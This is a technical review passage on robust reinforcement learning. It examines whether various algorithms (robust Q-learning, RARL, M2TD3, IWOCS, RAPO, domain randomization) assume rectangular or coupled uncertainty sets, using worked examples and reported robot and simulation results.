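A critic, meaning a network that estimates values, can take the model parameter ψ as an input. It then learns Q(s, a, ψ), the value of an action if the parameter stays at ψ for the whole episode. Such a critic can represent coupling, but only if the algorithm takes the minimum at the right point. In the two-model example, taking the lower value for each policy at the start correctly favours betting. If the algorithm takes the minimum only once the agent is at L, it plays safe, as the backup does.

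The usual maximum in the Q-learning target causes another problem. If the algorithm maximizes over actions separately for each ψ, the critic learns the value of a policy whose actions can depend on ψ, but it has to evaluate a single policy that does not observe ψ. Algorithms that train a second network to search for the worst ψ, such as M2TD3, must also settle when to take the minimum.

A designer without a continuous parameter could use a small ensemble of simulators, here one for A and one for B. If the algorithm takes the minimum over simulators at every step, it computes the ordinary worst-case backup and plays safe. If it instead samples one next state from each simulator and keeps the lower value, it can be even more pessimistic. At the start, L is worth 0.3 and R is worth 0, so the lower of two independent samples is above zero only if both simulators lead to L, which happens with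 probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The average is then 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.027, less than the 0.03 from the worst-case backup.

The algorithm can preserve the coupling by running complete episodes in each simulator, averaging the returns for each simulator separately, and then taking the lower average. But this requires whole episodes with the current policy, so the algorithm can no longer compute a target from any single stored transition.

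### Regularizers and the sets they imply

Some algorithms subtract a penalty from an ordinary value estimate instead of minimizing over models. Accompanying proofs show that the result is the same as a worst case over some uncertainty set. Whether such a method assumes rectangularity depends on which set the proof uses.

*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives the penalties for balls around a nominal kernel. For an (s,a)-rectangular ball of radius β and a known reward, the value of each action falls by γβκ(v), where κ(v) measures how much values differ between states. If the ball limits the sum of absolute changes in probability, κ(v) is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. In the total variation example, moving 0.2 of the probability changes two entries by 0.2 each, so β is 0.4. With values from 0 to 10,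 κ(v) is 5 and the penalty is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.8. Subtracting this from the ordinary target of 8.2 gives 6.4, as the dual formula did.

For an s-rectangular ball, the actions at a state share one budget, and the penalty also depends on how the policy divides probability among them. With the same measure of distance, the penalty is proportional to the probability of the most likely action, so randomizing equally between two actions halves it. Neither penalty links different states. Kumar and colleagues also don't require probabilities to be nonnegative, and they concede that their balls may therefore include absurd models and make the policy needlessly conservative.

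*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) similarly treats the R × min V term in the contamination target as a regularizer, which does not depend on the policy because the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. According to Kumar and colleagues, entropy regularization, which rewards an agent for acting randomly, protects only against adversarial changes to the reward. If so, its uncertainty set contains a single transition kernel, and there is no coupling between kernels to lose.

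The clearest case of an unstated assumption comes from Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*. Their declared objective is coupled. The transition function has a parameter vector w, such as friction, and nature picks one w from a set Ω for the whole problem. They note that most studies make such problems tractable by assuming a rectangular set. They then derive a Bellman equation for the parametric problem that subtracts, at each state-action pair, the penalty

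α ∫ ‖ ∇w P(s′ | s, a; w̄) V(s′) ‖ ds′

Here w̄ is the nominal parameter, α is the size of the set, and the gradient measures how the probability of s′ changes with w. The penalty approximates the effect of the worst w at that pair, and the worst w can differ from one pair to another. The derivation thus replaces the coupled objective with a local one. Because the norm is inside the integral, the formula even allows a different w for each next state.

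The penalty can be more pessimistic than the rectangular extension of the declared set. Suppose w changes the probability of a next state worth 10 to 0.5 + w and that of a state worth 6 to 0.5 − w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. The true worst case at this state-action pair is w = −0.1, which gives an expected next value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. The formula subtracts 0.1 × (10 + 6) from the nominal value of 8, which leaves 6.4. This is the value if both states have probability 0.4, but those probabilities sum to only 0.8.

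The version that learns without a model of the dynamics doesn't even have the shared parameter. Zhang and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian distribution around each observed next state and use its mean and covariance as w. They report better performance than the baselines in perturbed simulations and on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. These results suggest that the penalty is useful in practice, but they don't show that it solves the coupled problem in the paper's objective.

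### What the deep algorithms declare and achieve

Most of the other authors state the assumption explicitly. Panaganti and colleagues say their set satisfies the standard (s,a)-rectangularity condition. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) notes that its set is (s,a)-rectangular by definition. Lu and colleagues call the property central to the theory they build on, and they let nature choose a new distribution at every step. Newer network architectures have not changed the sets much. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with Wang and Zou's contamination update, which uses a separate uncertainty set for each state-action pair.

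There are exceptions. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a non-rectangular set when learning from recorded data, despite the computational difficulty.

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained on data from one nominal model and then changed the force on the cart, added noise to the actions or altered the stiffness of Hopper's leg joint. Averaged over 20 runs, RFQI kept more of its reward than the non-robust methods as the changes grew. On CartPole, it did about as well as a "soft-robust" DQN that trains on several models from the uncertainty set, and on Hopper it did better than the soft-robust alternative. A changed joint stiffness applies in every state, so these tests couple the perturbations across states even though the uncertainty set used in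 training is rectangular.

Wang and Zou tested their lookup-table version on CartPole and two small grid problems, FrozenLake and Taxi. It earned more reward than ordinary Q-learning when the training and test environments differed. On Taxi, it also did better than a version of RARL. However, the test environment sent the agent to the lowest-valued state with a fixed probability, which is the disturbance that the contamination target assumes.

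Lu and colleagues give the most detailed numbers. In their first experiment, the agent sees a number between 0 and 1 and can bet that the next one will be higher, bet that it will be lower, or not bet. It must estimate the two parameters of the underlying distribution from five samples. Lu and colleagues multiplied losses by a penalty factor and repeated the game 100 times. The table shows the average reward per step and the 5th percentile over the 100 games.

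| Penalty factor | DQN, mean | Robust DQN, mean | DQN, 5th percentile | Robust DQN, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.047 | −0.110 | 0.015 |
| 10 | −0.009 | 0.031 | −0.257 | 0.009 |

Robustness hurts performance slightly when gains and losses count equally, and helps a lot when losses count more. The uncertainty in this game is coupled across states, since the same two unknown parameters determine the transitions in every state. The algorithm instead uses a rectangular set, with a separate Sinkhorn ball for each state and action. Lu and colleagues compare the result with an ordinary DQN, but not with an agent that optimizes over the two parameters directly, so the experiment can't show how much performance is lost by using the rectangular set.

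In their second experiment, they trained agents on a simulator of the S&P 500 and tested them on the real index from 2021 to 2025, with five random seeds per agent. The ordinary DQN had an annual log return of 7.9 per cent, and its largest fall from a peak was 17.7 per cent. The robust agent returned 6.8 per cent with a largest fall of 10.8 per cent when it used the lowest level of smoothing and whichever of two radii limited losses better. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was 0.516, against 0.367 for the DQN. All five robust settings had lower volatility and smaller falls than the DQN, although one had a slightly lower Sharpe ratio.

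None of the agents matched the index, which returned 12.3 per cent. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, which understated the index's average growth by about a fifth, and point out that robustness cannot correct an underestimate. Coupling would not obviously help. An uncertainty set with one unknown growth rate for the whole period would be coupled, but its worst case would still be low growth, so the agent would still invest too little.

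## Training against an adversary that perturbs each step

Robust Q-learning computes the worst distribution with a formula, whereas adversarial training uses a second learner, the adversary, to find it. The adversary disturbs the agent during training and earns whatever reward the agent loses. The designer decides what the adversary may do, such as push on a leg or change a mass. Designers often don't write down an uncertainty set, but these decisions imply one. For any fixed adversary policy, the agent faces an ordinary decision process with a single kernel, so the uncertainty set contains one kernel for every policy the adversary could adopt.

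The shape of this uncertainty set depends on how often the adversary can choose a new perturbation, what it observes when it chooses, and whether its choices share a budget.

| Design | What the adversary observes | What limits it | Kernels it can induce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces on the body (RARL) | State | Force at each step | s-rectangular |
| Random replacement of the agent's action | State | Probability of replacement | s-rectangular, but the (s,a) backup is also exact |
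| Addition to the agent's action | State | Size of the addition | s-rectangular |
| New simulator parameters at every step (M3DDPG) | State | Parameter range | Rectangular extension of a coupled set |
| One choice of simulator parameters per episode (M2TD3) | Nothing during the episode | Parameter range | Coupled |
| Slowly changing simulator parameters | State, action and current parameters | Parameter range and change per step | Coupled over time |
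| False observations | True state | Size of the distortion | One kernel, with a state the agent cannot see reliably |

### Forces on the body

RARL is the best-known design. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train two neural networks in turn, holding one still while the other learns. At every time step both networks receive the state, and they act simultaneously. The agent moves its joints, and the adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the simulated body. If the adversary's policy ν picks force b in state s with probability ν(s, b), the agent faces the kernel

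P_ν(s, a, s′) = Σ_b ν(s, b) P(s, a, b, s′)

The adversary's choice of forces in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Combining the transition kernels of two adversary policies state by state therefore gives a kernel that some adversary policy could produce, so the set of kernels is s-rectangular. It is not (s,a)-rectangular, because the adversary chooses its force without seeing the agent's action. A push from the left might topple a robot that leans right but steady one that leans left, and the adversary cannot choose the worst push for each action separately.

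This adversary's network is fixed during an episode, so it induces a single transition kernel. But the force it applies can differ from state to state, which makes it as damaging to a stationary policy as an adversary that makes a new choice at each step.

Pinto and colleagues treat the breadth of the set as an advantage. They note that high friction resembles an extra force against the direction of motion, and hypothesize that a policy robust to all disturbances will also be robust to changes in friction or mass. This is the reasoning behind a rectangular extension. The agent gets a valid but pessimistic guarantee if the permitted forces can reproduce every friction level, but not otherwise. For example, the Hopper adversary pushes only on the foot, so it can't exactly reproduce a heavier torso.

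Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. On four simulated robots, policies trained with RARL got higher average rewards than those trained with the same learning algorithm without an adversary, even in tests with no disturbance. That is good evidence that the training helps, but we can infer little from an improvement without disturbances about which worst case the agent has been prepared for.

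### Interference with the agent's actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary tamper with the agent's commands instead of the body. In their first design, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. An agent that attempts action a then faces

P_ν(s, a, ·) = (1 − α) P(s, a, ·) + α Σ_b ν(s, b) P(s, b, ·)

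Tessler and colleagues call this set convex and rectangular. In this report's terms it is s-rectangular, because all the actions at a state share the second term. That term does not depend on which action the agent attempted, so the most damaging replacement is the same for every action. The (s,a) backup therefore still gives the right answer, even though the actions share that term. This is also why Tessler and colleagues could prove that some deterministic policy is optimal.

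In the second design, the body executes (1 − α)a + αb, a blend of the agent's command a and the adversary's command b. The worst b now depends on a. Suppose that both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, α is ½, and the reward is the square of the executed number. If the adversary can predict a, it plays −a and the reward is 0. If the agent instead picks 1 or −1 by a coin flip, the average reward is at least 0.25, because no single b cancels both. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy in this design may have to randomize.

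Their deep algorithm nevertheless trains deterministic networks for both players, which they acknowledge is suboptimal for the second design. An adversary that has adapted to a deterministic agent and observes the state can predict the action, so it is as strong as one that observes the action directly. For deterministic policies, the worst case over an s-rectangular set therefore equals the worst case over its (s,a)-rectangular extension. Many deep methods for continuous control use deterministic policies, so the choice between these two sets does not change their worst case.

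Tessler and colleagues tuned their algorithm on Hopper, using body masses absent from training, and then tested it on other simulated robots. Both designs beat the baseline on most of these, with and without perturbations. The first design did worse than the baseline at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the task. Body mass is a coupled parameter, so these tests don't match the uncertainty set used in training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) similarly argues that action interference is better suited to uncertainty about actions than to persistent disturbances to the dynamics.

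### What a smooth adversary network rules out

The derivations above assume that the adversary can adopt any policy. In practice, it is a neural network of limited size (RARL's has two hidden layers of 64 units), which tends to give similar outputs in similar states and can't change them abruptly between neighbouring states. The kernels it can induce therefore do not form a full product.

This restriction has little to do with the coupling a designer cares about. A smooth function of the bob's speed and direction can still produce the implausible pendulum described earlier, whose mass changes to suit the adversary. In the two-model example, a network only has to distinguish L from R to choose model A in one and model B in the other. A smooth network could also output the same mass everywhere, but training does not reward it for doing so.

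Gradient descent may fail to find the worst cases, which is another reason networks miss them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains an agent against a group of adversaries and updates only the most damaging few. In its tests, training against RARL's single adversary gave reasonable protection against random noise in the actions, but training against the group gave better protection against adversaries trained to defeat the finished policy. Updating every adversary in the group left the agent weak even against the worst member of its own group.

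*Taming the Adversary* notes that RARL's adversary can also fail in the opposite way, by learning faster than the agent, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. Tessler and colleagues found that giving the adversary more updates than the agent hurt performance, although their theory for the first design predicts no difference. An undertrained adversary may make the agent less conservative, but it does so by overlooking kernels at random, including plausible ones.

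### Which adversary M2TD3 trains against

M2TD3 uses a simulator in which the designer can adjust parameters ω, such as friction and torso mass. It extends TD3, a standard algorithm that trains a deterministic policy network alongside a critic. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) say they assume that ω stays the same throughout an episode. In the paper that introduces IWOCS, Zouitine and colleagues instead describe M2TD3's adversary as a function of the state and conclude that the algorithm solves the step-by-step problem, but M2TD3's update rule supports Tanabe and colleagues' account.

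M2TD3's critic takes the parameter as an input. For a transition recorded under ω, its target is

y = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′), ω)

where μ is the agent's policy. The same ω appears at the next state, so the critic learns what happens if the parameter never changes. Tanabe and colleagues contrast this with M3DDPG, a method designed for several interacting agents, whose target is

y = r + γ min over ω′ of Q(s′, μ(s′), ω′)

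Here nature picks a new parameter at the next state, whatever it picked before.

The adversary's own update points the same way. M2TD3 looks for

min over ω of the average over sampled states s of Q(s, μ(s), ω)

M2TD3's objective takes the minimum over ω outside the average, so all states share one worst parameter vector. For a step-by-step adversary, the minimum would be inside the average, with a separate ω for each state. M2TD3 keeps five candidate parameter vectors rather than an adversary network. It finds the candidate with the lowest average value, adjusts the policy to do better against it, and adjusts the candidate to make the policy do worse. The algorithm is therefore designed for a fixed adversary and a coupled uncertainty set.

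M2TD3 only approximates the worst-case return over complete episodes under one parameter. To smooth the critic, it adds random noise to ω at the next state, so the critic strictly evaluates a parameter that varies between steps, although the noise isn't chosen to hurt the agent. A more important approximation is that M2TD3 averages over states sampled from past transitions, which were collected under various parameters.

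This can change which action M2TD3 chooses in the two-model example. Suppose the memory holds equal numbers of episodes from A and B, and each episode contributes its starting state and the state it reaches next. With an exact critic, betting has an average value of 0.30 under either model, while playing safe has 0.51 under A and 0.09 under B. M2TD3 would then correctly bet. If all the episodes in the memory come from A, the lower of the two models' averages is 0.10 for betting and 0.15 for playing safe, so M2TD3 would play safe. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and reduce it by gradually concentrating practice on parameters near the current worst candidates.

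Tanabe and colleagues ran each method ten times on 19 tasks with one to three unknown parameters. They tested each policy on a grid of fixed parameters and took the lowest average reward as its worst-case score. The most informative comparison is between M3DDPG and a version of M2TD3 that uses the same older base algorithm, DDPG. The M2TD3 version had the better worst-case score in 17 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. On a running robot with unknown friction, it scored 2,240, against −130 for M3DDPG. Tanabe and colleagues attribute the gap to M3DDPG's needlessly strong adversary. Differences in training stability could also contribute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing the coupling.

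The full M2TD3 also beat domain randomization in 13 of the 19 tasks. Domain randomization trains on randomly drawn parameters and maximizes the average return. It did better on both tasks with deliberately small parameter ranges. The choice of parameter makes less difference in those tasks, and averages are easier to optimize than minima.

Rectangularity does not explain RARL's poor results in these experiments. Tanabe and colleagues replaced its force network with a single parameter vector that ignores the state, which gives it the same coupled objective as M2TD3. The remaining difference was the optimization. RARL optimizes each player in turn against the other, and Tanabe and colleagues show that this can diverge even on a simple function. Suppose one player chooses x to maximize y² − x² + cxy, and the other chooses y to minimize it. The best replies are x = cy/2 and y = −cx/2. If c is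 greater than 2, each reply is larger in magnitude than the last, so the players move away from the solution at x = y = 0.

The name RARL therefore covers at least two uncertainty sets. The set is s-rectangular if the adversary reads the state and coupled if the adversary outputs a constant. We can't tell from an algorithm's name whether it assumes rectangularity, but we may be able to tell from its adversary's inputs.

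### Attacks on observations

Some adversaries falsify the agent's observations instead of changing its body or the simulator. Zouitine and colleagues note that this makes the problem partially observable, and that training against them is meant to protect against misleading observations rather than unknown dynamics.

The uncertainty set in this case contains a single kernel, because the agent's action always affects the true state in the same way. If the adversary can distort the observation of each true state independently, its choices form a product over states, much as they do in RARL. The worst-case Bellman backup models the agent incorrectly. It chooses the best action for each true state, but an agent that receives the same observation in two states has to respond to both in the same way.

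Suppose the agent starts in one of two equally likely states, and must go left in the first and right in the second. With correct observations it always succeeds. If the adversary can make both states look alike, no policy succeeds more than half the time, even though the transition probabilities are known exactly. The difficulty is that the agent lacks information, and describing such a method's kernels as rectangular or coupled would miss this.

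### Adversaries with a limited rate of change

A designer can keep an adversary that acts at every step but limit which combinations of moves it can make across steps. A hard limit on the total force over an episode does this, because force used early is not available later. A cap on the force at each step does not link the steps. Nor does a penalty for each disturbance, such as the quadratic one in an earlier method that *Taming the Adversary* describes, as long as the penalty is a sum over steps. The penalty for a push in one state does not depend on pushes elsewhere, so the adversary can still choose separately in every state.

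Another approach limits how much a disturbance can change between steps. GRAD, the Game-theoretic Response Approach for Adversarial Defense, does this for disturbances to both actions and observations. As Zouitine and colleagues describe it, GRAD builds on the random replacement of actions and trains the agent against a population of adversaries. Their own method, the time-constrained robust MDP, applies the same idea to simulator parameters. The parameter vector ψ can move by at most L per step:

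‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L

If L = 0, the adversary must keep its initial parameter, and the problem is the coupled one. If L is as large as the parameter range, the adversary can pick any value at any step. Intermediate values of L couple the dynamics over time. For example, the adversary can make a pendulum heavy early in the episode and light later, but not heavy on every upswing and light on every downswing. Zouitine and colleagues set L to 0.001, with each parameter scaled to [0, 1] and episodes of 1,000 steps, so a parameter takes at least a full episode to cross its range.

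Adding the current ψ to the state makes a worst-case Bellman backup exact, as enlarging the state does in the "lightning" model, and Zouitine and colleagues prove that the backup converges. But the resulting policy requires ψ as an input, which is seldom available on a real robot. The practical version hides ψ from the agent, so the guarantee no longer applies. Zouitine and colleagues also argue that limiting the adversary in this way does not exclude optimal solutions of the original robust problem, but that argument assumes (s,a)-rectangularity, which they set out to avoid.

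They tested the method on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with three unknown parameters per task and ten random seeds per method. TC-M2TD3 and TC-RARL are the time-constrained versions of M2TD3 and RARL. The table shows scores averaged over the five tasks, scaled so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. In the first column, an adversary changes the parameters slowly during the episode. The other two columns use a grid of 1,000 fixed parameter settings.

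| Method | Slowly changing adversary | Worst fixed setting | Average over fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 ± 0.40 | 1.02 ± 0.68 | 2.91 ± 0.73 |
| TC-RARL | 1.46 ± 0.60 | 0.92 ± 1.29 | 1.53 ± 0.64 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 ± 0.54 | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.58 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| RARL | −0.08 ± 0.37 | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |

TC-M2TD3 does far better than the other methods against a slowly changing adversary, which is the condition it trained for, and on average over fixed settings. In the worst fixed setting, it scores almost the same as M2TD3, and the difference is much smaller than the error bars. The results support the claim that time constraints make agents less conservative, but they do not show any gain in worst-case return against a fixed adversary.

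The averages also hide TC-M2TD3's failure on Ant, a four-legged robot. It scored −0.06 there in the worst fixed setting, no better than a method with no robustness training, while M2TD3 scored 1. TC-M2TD3 made up for this on the other four tasks, but one of them, HumanoidStandup, deserves little weight in the first column. M2TD3's unscaled result on that task is slightly below TD3's (102,839 against 104,877), which is inconsistent with their scaled scores of 1 and 0. Without HumanoidStandup, the averages against the slow adversary are 2.62 for TC-M2TD3 and 1.62 for domain randomization, so TC-M2TD3 still ranks higher.

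Zouitine and colleagues present the improvement as a benefit of dropping rectangularity. For M2TD3, this is hard to reconcile with their implementation. Their baseline was the original code, which looks for one worst parameter per episode. For TC-M2TD3, they replaced that parameter with a network that receives the state, the action and the current ψ. The baseline thus already had a coupled objective, and the new version gave the adversary more freedom during the episode, not less. The gain must therefore come from something else. Perhaps the drifting parameter exposes the agent to a wider range of conditions, as domain randomization does, or perhaps the new adversary is easier to train against. The conservatism explanation is more plausible for RARL, but Tanabe and colleagues' results suggest that unstable optimization accounts for some of RARL's poor performance.

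### Searching for fixed worst cases with IWOCS

IWOCS, short for Incremental Worst-Case Search, avoids training two players at once. It starts with one model and finds the best policy for it by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then searches the uncertainty set for the model in which that policy does worst over complete episodes, adds this model to a list, and solves it as well. For each state and action, the algorithm takes the lowest of the optimal values under the models on the list:

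Qᵢ(s, a) = min over models j on the list of Q*ⱼ(s, a)

The next policy picks the action with the highest Qᵢ in each state. The search ends when a policy's return in its worst model matches the value that Qᵢ predicts at the start.

The search for the worst model preserves coupling because it compares complete models, but the formula for Qᵢ loses it because the minimum can come from a different model at each state and action. In the two-model example, the result therefore depends on which model comes first. Starting from B, IWOCS finds that betting is optimal, with a return of 0.10. Betting also returns 0.10 under A, so the search ends with the correct policy. Starting from A, IWOCS first plays safe and finds that B is the worst model for that policy. With both models on the list, Qᵢ at L is 0.3 for playing safe and 0 for betting, so the agent still plays safe. The worst model is again B, which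 is already on the list, so the algorithm stops with a guarantee of 0.03.

Zouitine and colleagues illustrate IWOCS with a "windy walk", in which an agent crosses a grid through one of three corridors and loses a point for every step. Wind knocks the agent back with probability α in the top corridor, α³ in the middle one and α⁶ in the bottom one, where α takes one of 25 values between 0 and 0.5. At α = 0.5, the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.016. IWOCS found the worst α after two iterations and reached the same value as the worst-case Bellman backup.

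The wind in all three corridors depends on a single number, α, so the set is coupled. But stronger wind slows the agent down wherever it blows, so the highest α is the worst model at every state and action, and the backup is exact. The windy walk therefore shows that a search over fixed models can recover the standard answer, but it doesn't show that the search can improve on that answer. Zouitine and colleagues report that a deep version of IWOCS is competitive with other robust methods on standard robot benchmarks.

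### Combining local and whole-simulator adversaries

More recent work has not abandoned the rectangular set. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that explicit adversaries such as RARL's leave blind spots, since they try only some of the possible disturbances. Their method, RAPO, declares an (s,a)-rectangular set in which each next-state distribution lies within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the nominal one. The worst case then has a dual formula:

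lowest expected next value = max over η of { −(1/η) log E[e^(−ηV(s′))] − ε/η }

The expectation is taken under the nominal kernel, and a higher η gives more weight to bad outcomes. A network outputs η for each state, and optionally for each action. This network resembles the dual network in robust Q-learning more than RARL's adversary, because it applies no disturbance.

RAPO adds a second adversary that works on an ensemble of complete simulators with different physical parameters. It shifts weight toward the simulators in which the agent does badly, within a limit on how far the weights can move from their starting values. Its stated objective is the lowest weighted average of the agent's returns across the ensemble that this limit allows. This objective preserves the coupling because each simulator contributes the return of whole episodes.

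The algorithm for computing targets loses the link between L and R again, because it draws each next state from the weighted ensemble. Suppose the ensemble contains models A and B with equal weights. Averaging the returns of whole episodes gives 0.10 for betting and 0.20 for playing safe. Drawing from the mixture at each step makes L and R equally likely and gives both the bet and R an even chance of winning, so betting appears to be worth 0.50 and playing safe 0.40. This reverses the ranking and makes both values far too high. Kim and Sreenath then apply the pessimistic formula to the sampled values, which lowers them separately at each state and action but cannot restore the link.

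## Domain randomization and the choice of training distribution

Domain randomization deals with model uncertainty without an adversary. The designer sets a range for each uncertain simulator parameter, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, and a probability distribution over those ranges. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a value for every parameter, and the agent acts under those values until the episode ends. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return over many such episodes. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used this method on a robot arm. Their objective is

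max over π of E[ R(π, P_ψ) ], with ψ drawn from ρ

where ψ is the list of parameters, P_ψ is the transition kernel they produce and ρ is the designer's distribution.

*Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization* (Lien, Hsieh and Wang, 2023) defines domain randomization in the same way. The parameter ranges determine an uncertainty set, and the agent maximizes its average return over that set. The set can be the same coupled one that M2TD3 uses, but the objective is the average return rather than the minimum, so training involves no search for a worst case, rectangular or coupled.

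### One draw per episode or one per step

Whether the coupling is preserved depends on how often the simulator draws new parameters. If it draws them once per episode, every transition in the episode comes from the same kernel, so the objective averages full-episode returns, each generated by a single model.

If the simulator instead makes a fresh, independent draw at every step, the probability of each next state is

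P̄(s, a, s′) = E[ P_ψ(s, a, s′) ]

whatever happened earlier in the episode. The agent then faces an ordinary decision process with a single kernel, the average one, and has nothing to learn about which model it is in. The average kernel is usually not the kernel of the average parameters. If an object weighs 1 kg or 3 kg with equal probability at each step, a push has two possible results, neither of which is what would happen to a 2 kg object.

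How often the model is drawn can reverse the agent's choice in the two-model example, as seen with RAPO's targets. Let w be the weight on model A. With one draw per episode, betting returns 0.10 and playing safe returns 0.37w + 0.03(1 − w), so betting is better when w is below 7/34, or about 0.21. With a fresh draw at every step, the bet wins at L with probability 1 − w, which beats the safe action's 0.3 when w is below 0.7. For any weight between these two thresholds, drawing once per episode favours playing safe, while drawing at every step favours betting.

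They differ because arriving at L is evidence about the model only if the model stays the same. With equal weights and one draw per episode, 90 per cent of the episodes that reach L come from A, so the bet wins there only 10 per cent of the time. With fresh draws, arriving at L is uninformative, so the bet wins half the time.

A learning algorithm can also mix up models that the simulator keeps separate. A critic that receives neither ψ nor the agent's history learns one value per state, averaged over all the episodes that pass through it. This doesn't matter in the two-model example, but in longer problems, episodes from different models can reach the same state by different routes, and the critic then assigns them all the same value. Peng and colleagues avoid this by storing ψ with each episode and giving it to the critic. Their target uses the same ψ at the next state and the action of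 a policy that does not observe ψ. It therefore also avoids the error described earlier, in which a critic evaluates actions that depend on a parameter the agent can't observe.

### What robot training redraws, and when

Peng and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, then tested it on the real arm. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each link, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction and the height of the table. Most stayed fixed for an episode, but the observation noise and the time between actions changed at every step.

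Randomization made a large difference. On the real arm, a memoryless policy trained without it failed in all 10 trials, while one trained with it succeeded in 67 per cent of 12 trials. A policy with memory succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials. Peng and colleagues then retrained that policy with one source of randomness removed at a time:

| Randomness removed | Success on the real arm | Trials |
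|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 28 |
| Link masses | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| Observation noise | 25% | 12 |

Removing the quantities that change at every step caused the two largest drops. The samples are small, but the results suggest that much of the benefit had little to do with coupled uncertainty about the arm's physics.

To train the robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI drew some random values once per episode and others at every step, sometimes for the same quantity. The action delay was the product of several factors, one redrawn each episode and another at each step. The observations had one noise term that lasted for the episode and another that changed at every step.

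The project also automated the choice of distribution. Automatic domain randomization starts with a single calibrated environment and tests the agent at the edges of each parameter's range. If the agent averages at least 20 successes at an edge, the range expands, and if it averages 10 or fewer, the range contracts. An adversary would instead concentrate on the settings where the agent fails.

The OpenAI team compared this method with manually chosen ranges on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations. Both policies trained for nearly 14 days. Over 10 trials each on the real hand, the automatic version averaged 13.3 consecutive successes and the manual version averaged 2.7. The manual version did slightly better in simulation (42.5 against 40.5), but those tests used the ranges it was trained on. A longer and larger automatic run reached 32.0 on the real hand.

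In each episode, the hand also trained against a new neural network with random weights, which disturbed the hand's actions and pushed on the object in response to the positions of both. Like RARL's adversary, such a network can apply a different disturbance in each state, so the resulting kernel need not match any single setting of mass and friction. But the network isn't trained to lower the agent's return, so the agent still optimizes an average. The team found that random networks gave better transfer between simulations than trained adversaries did, and attributed this to the random networks' greater diversity.

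Recent work on humanoid robots still keeps physical parameters fixed within an episode. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) redraws the properties of the robot, its joints and its controller at each reset. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), on a humanoid with extra limbs, draws its parameters independently at the start of each episode unless it specifies otherwise. Three other projects draw some or all of their randomized parameters only once, when training starts: *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), *CrossBFM* (2026), which trains a controller for several humanoid bodies, and *Push the Limit* (2026), on high-speed sprinting.

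| System | When it draws physical parameters | Disturbances during the episode |
|---|---|---|
| *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* | At each reset | A random impulse every 5 seconds |
| *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* | At the start of training | Periodic changes to the robot's velocity |
| *CrossBFM* | At startup | A push every 1–3 seconds |
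| *Push the Limit* | Some at startup, some at each reset | A push every 5–10 seconds |

The dynamics in different states stay coupled when parameters are drawn at startup. This kind of training usually runs many copies of the simulator in parallel, and each copy keeps its own values throughout, so the agent in effect trains on a finite list of models, one per copy. The pushes add noise to every model without changing which dynamics occur together. *Humanoid SRL* draws its parameters independently, but the uncertainty set is still not rectangular, because within each model the mass and the friction each have the same value in every state.

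### An average can agree with a worst case

With equal weights on A and B, domain randomization trains the agent to play safe, because playing safe does so much better in A that its average return is higher (0.20 against 0.10). The worst-case Bellman backup also trains the agent to play safe, but for a different reason.

The two methods choose different actions if the safe action wins with probability 0.05 instead of 0.3. Its average return then falls to 0.075, so domain randomization switches to betting, while the backup still selects the safe action.

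A high average return guarantees little about the worst case. Lien and colleagues quote a lower bound on the worst-case return, which is the average return minus a penalty that grows with the average distance between the worst kernel and the others. Suppose that rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.99, and this average total variation distance is 0.01. The penalty is then 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 198, even though no return can exceed 100. They acknowledge that the bound can be vacuous and derive a tighter one for smooth dynamics and rewards.

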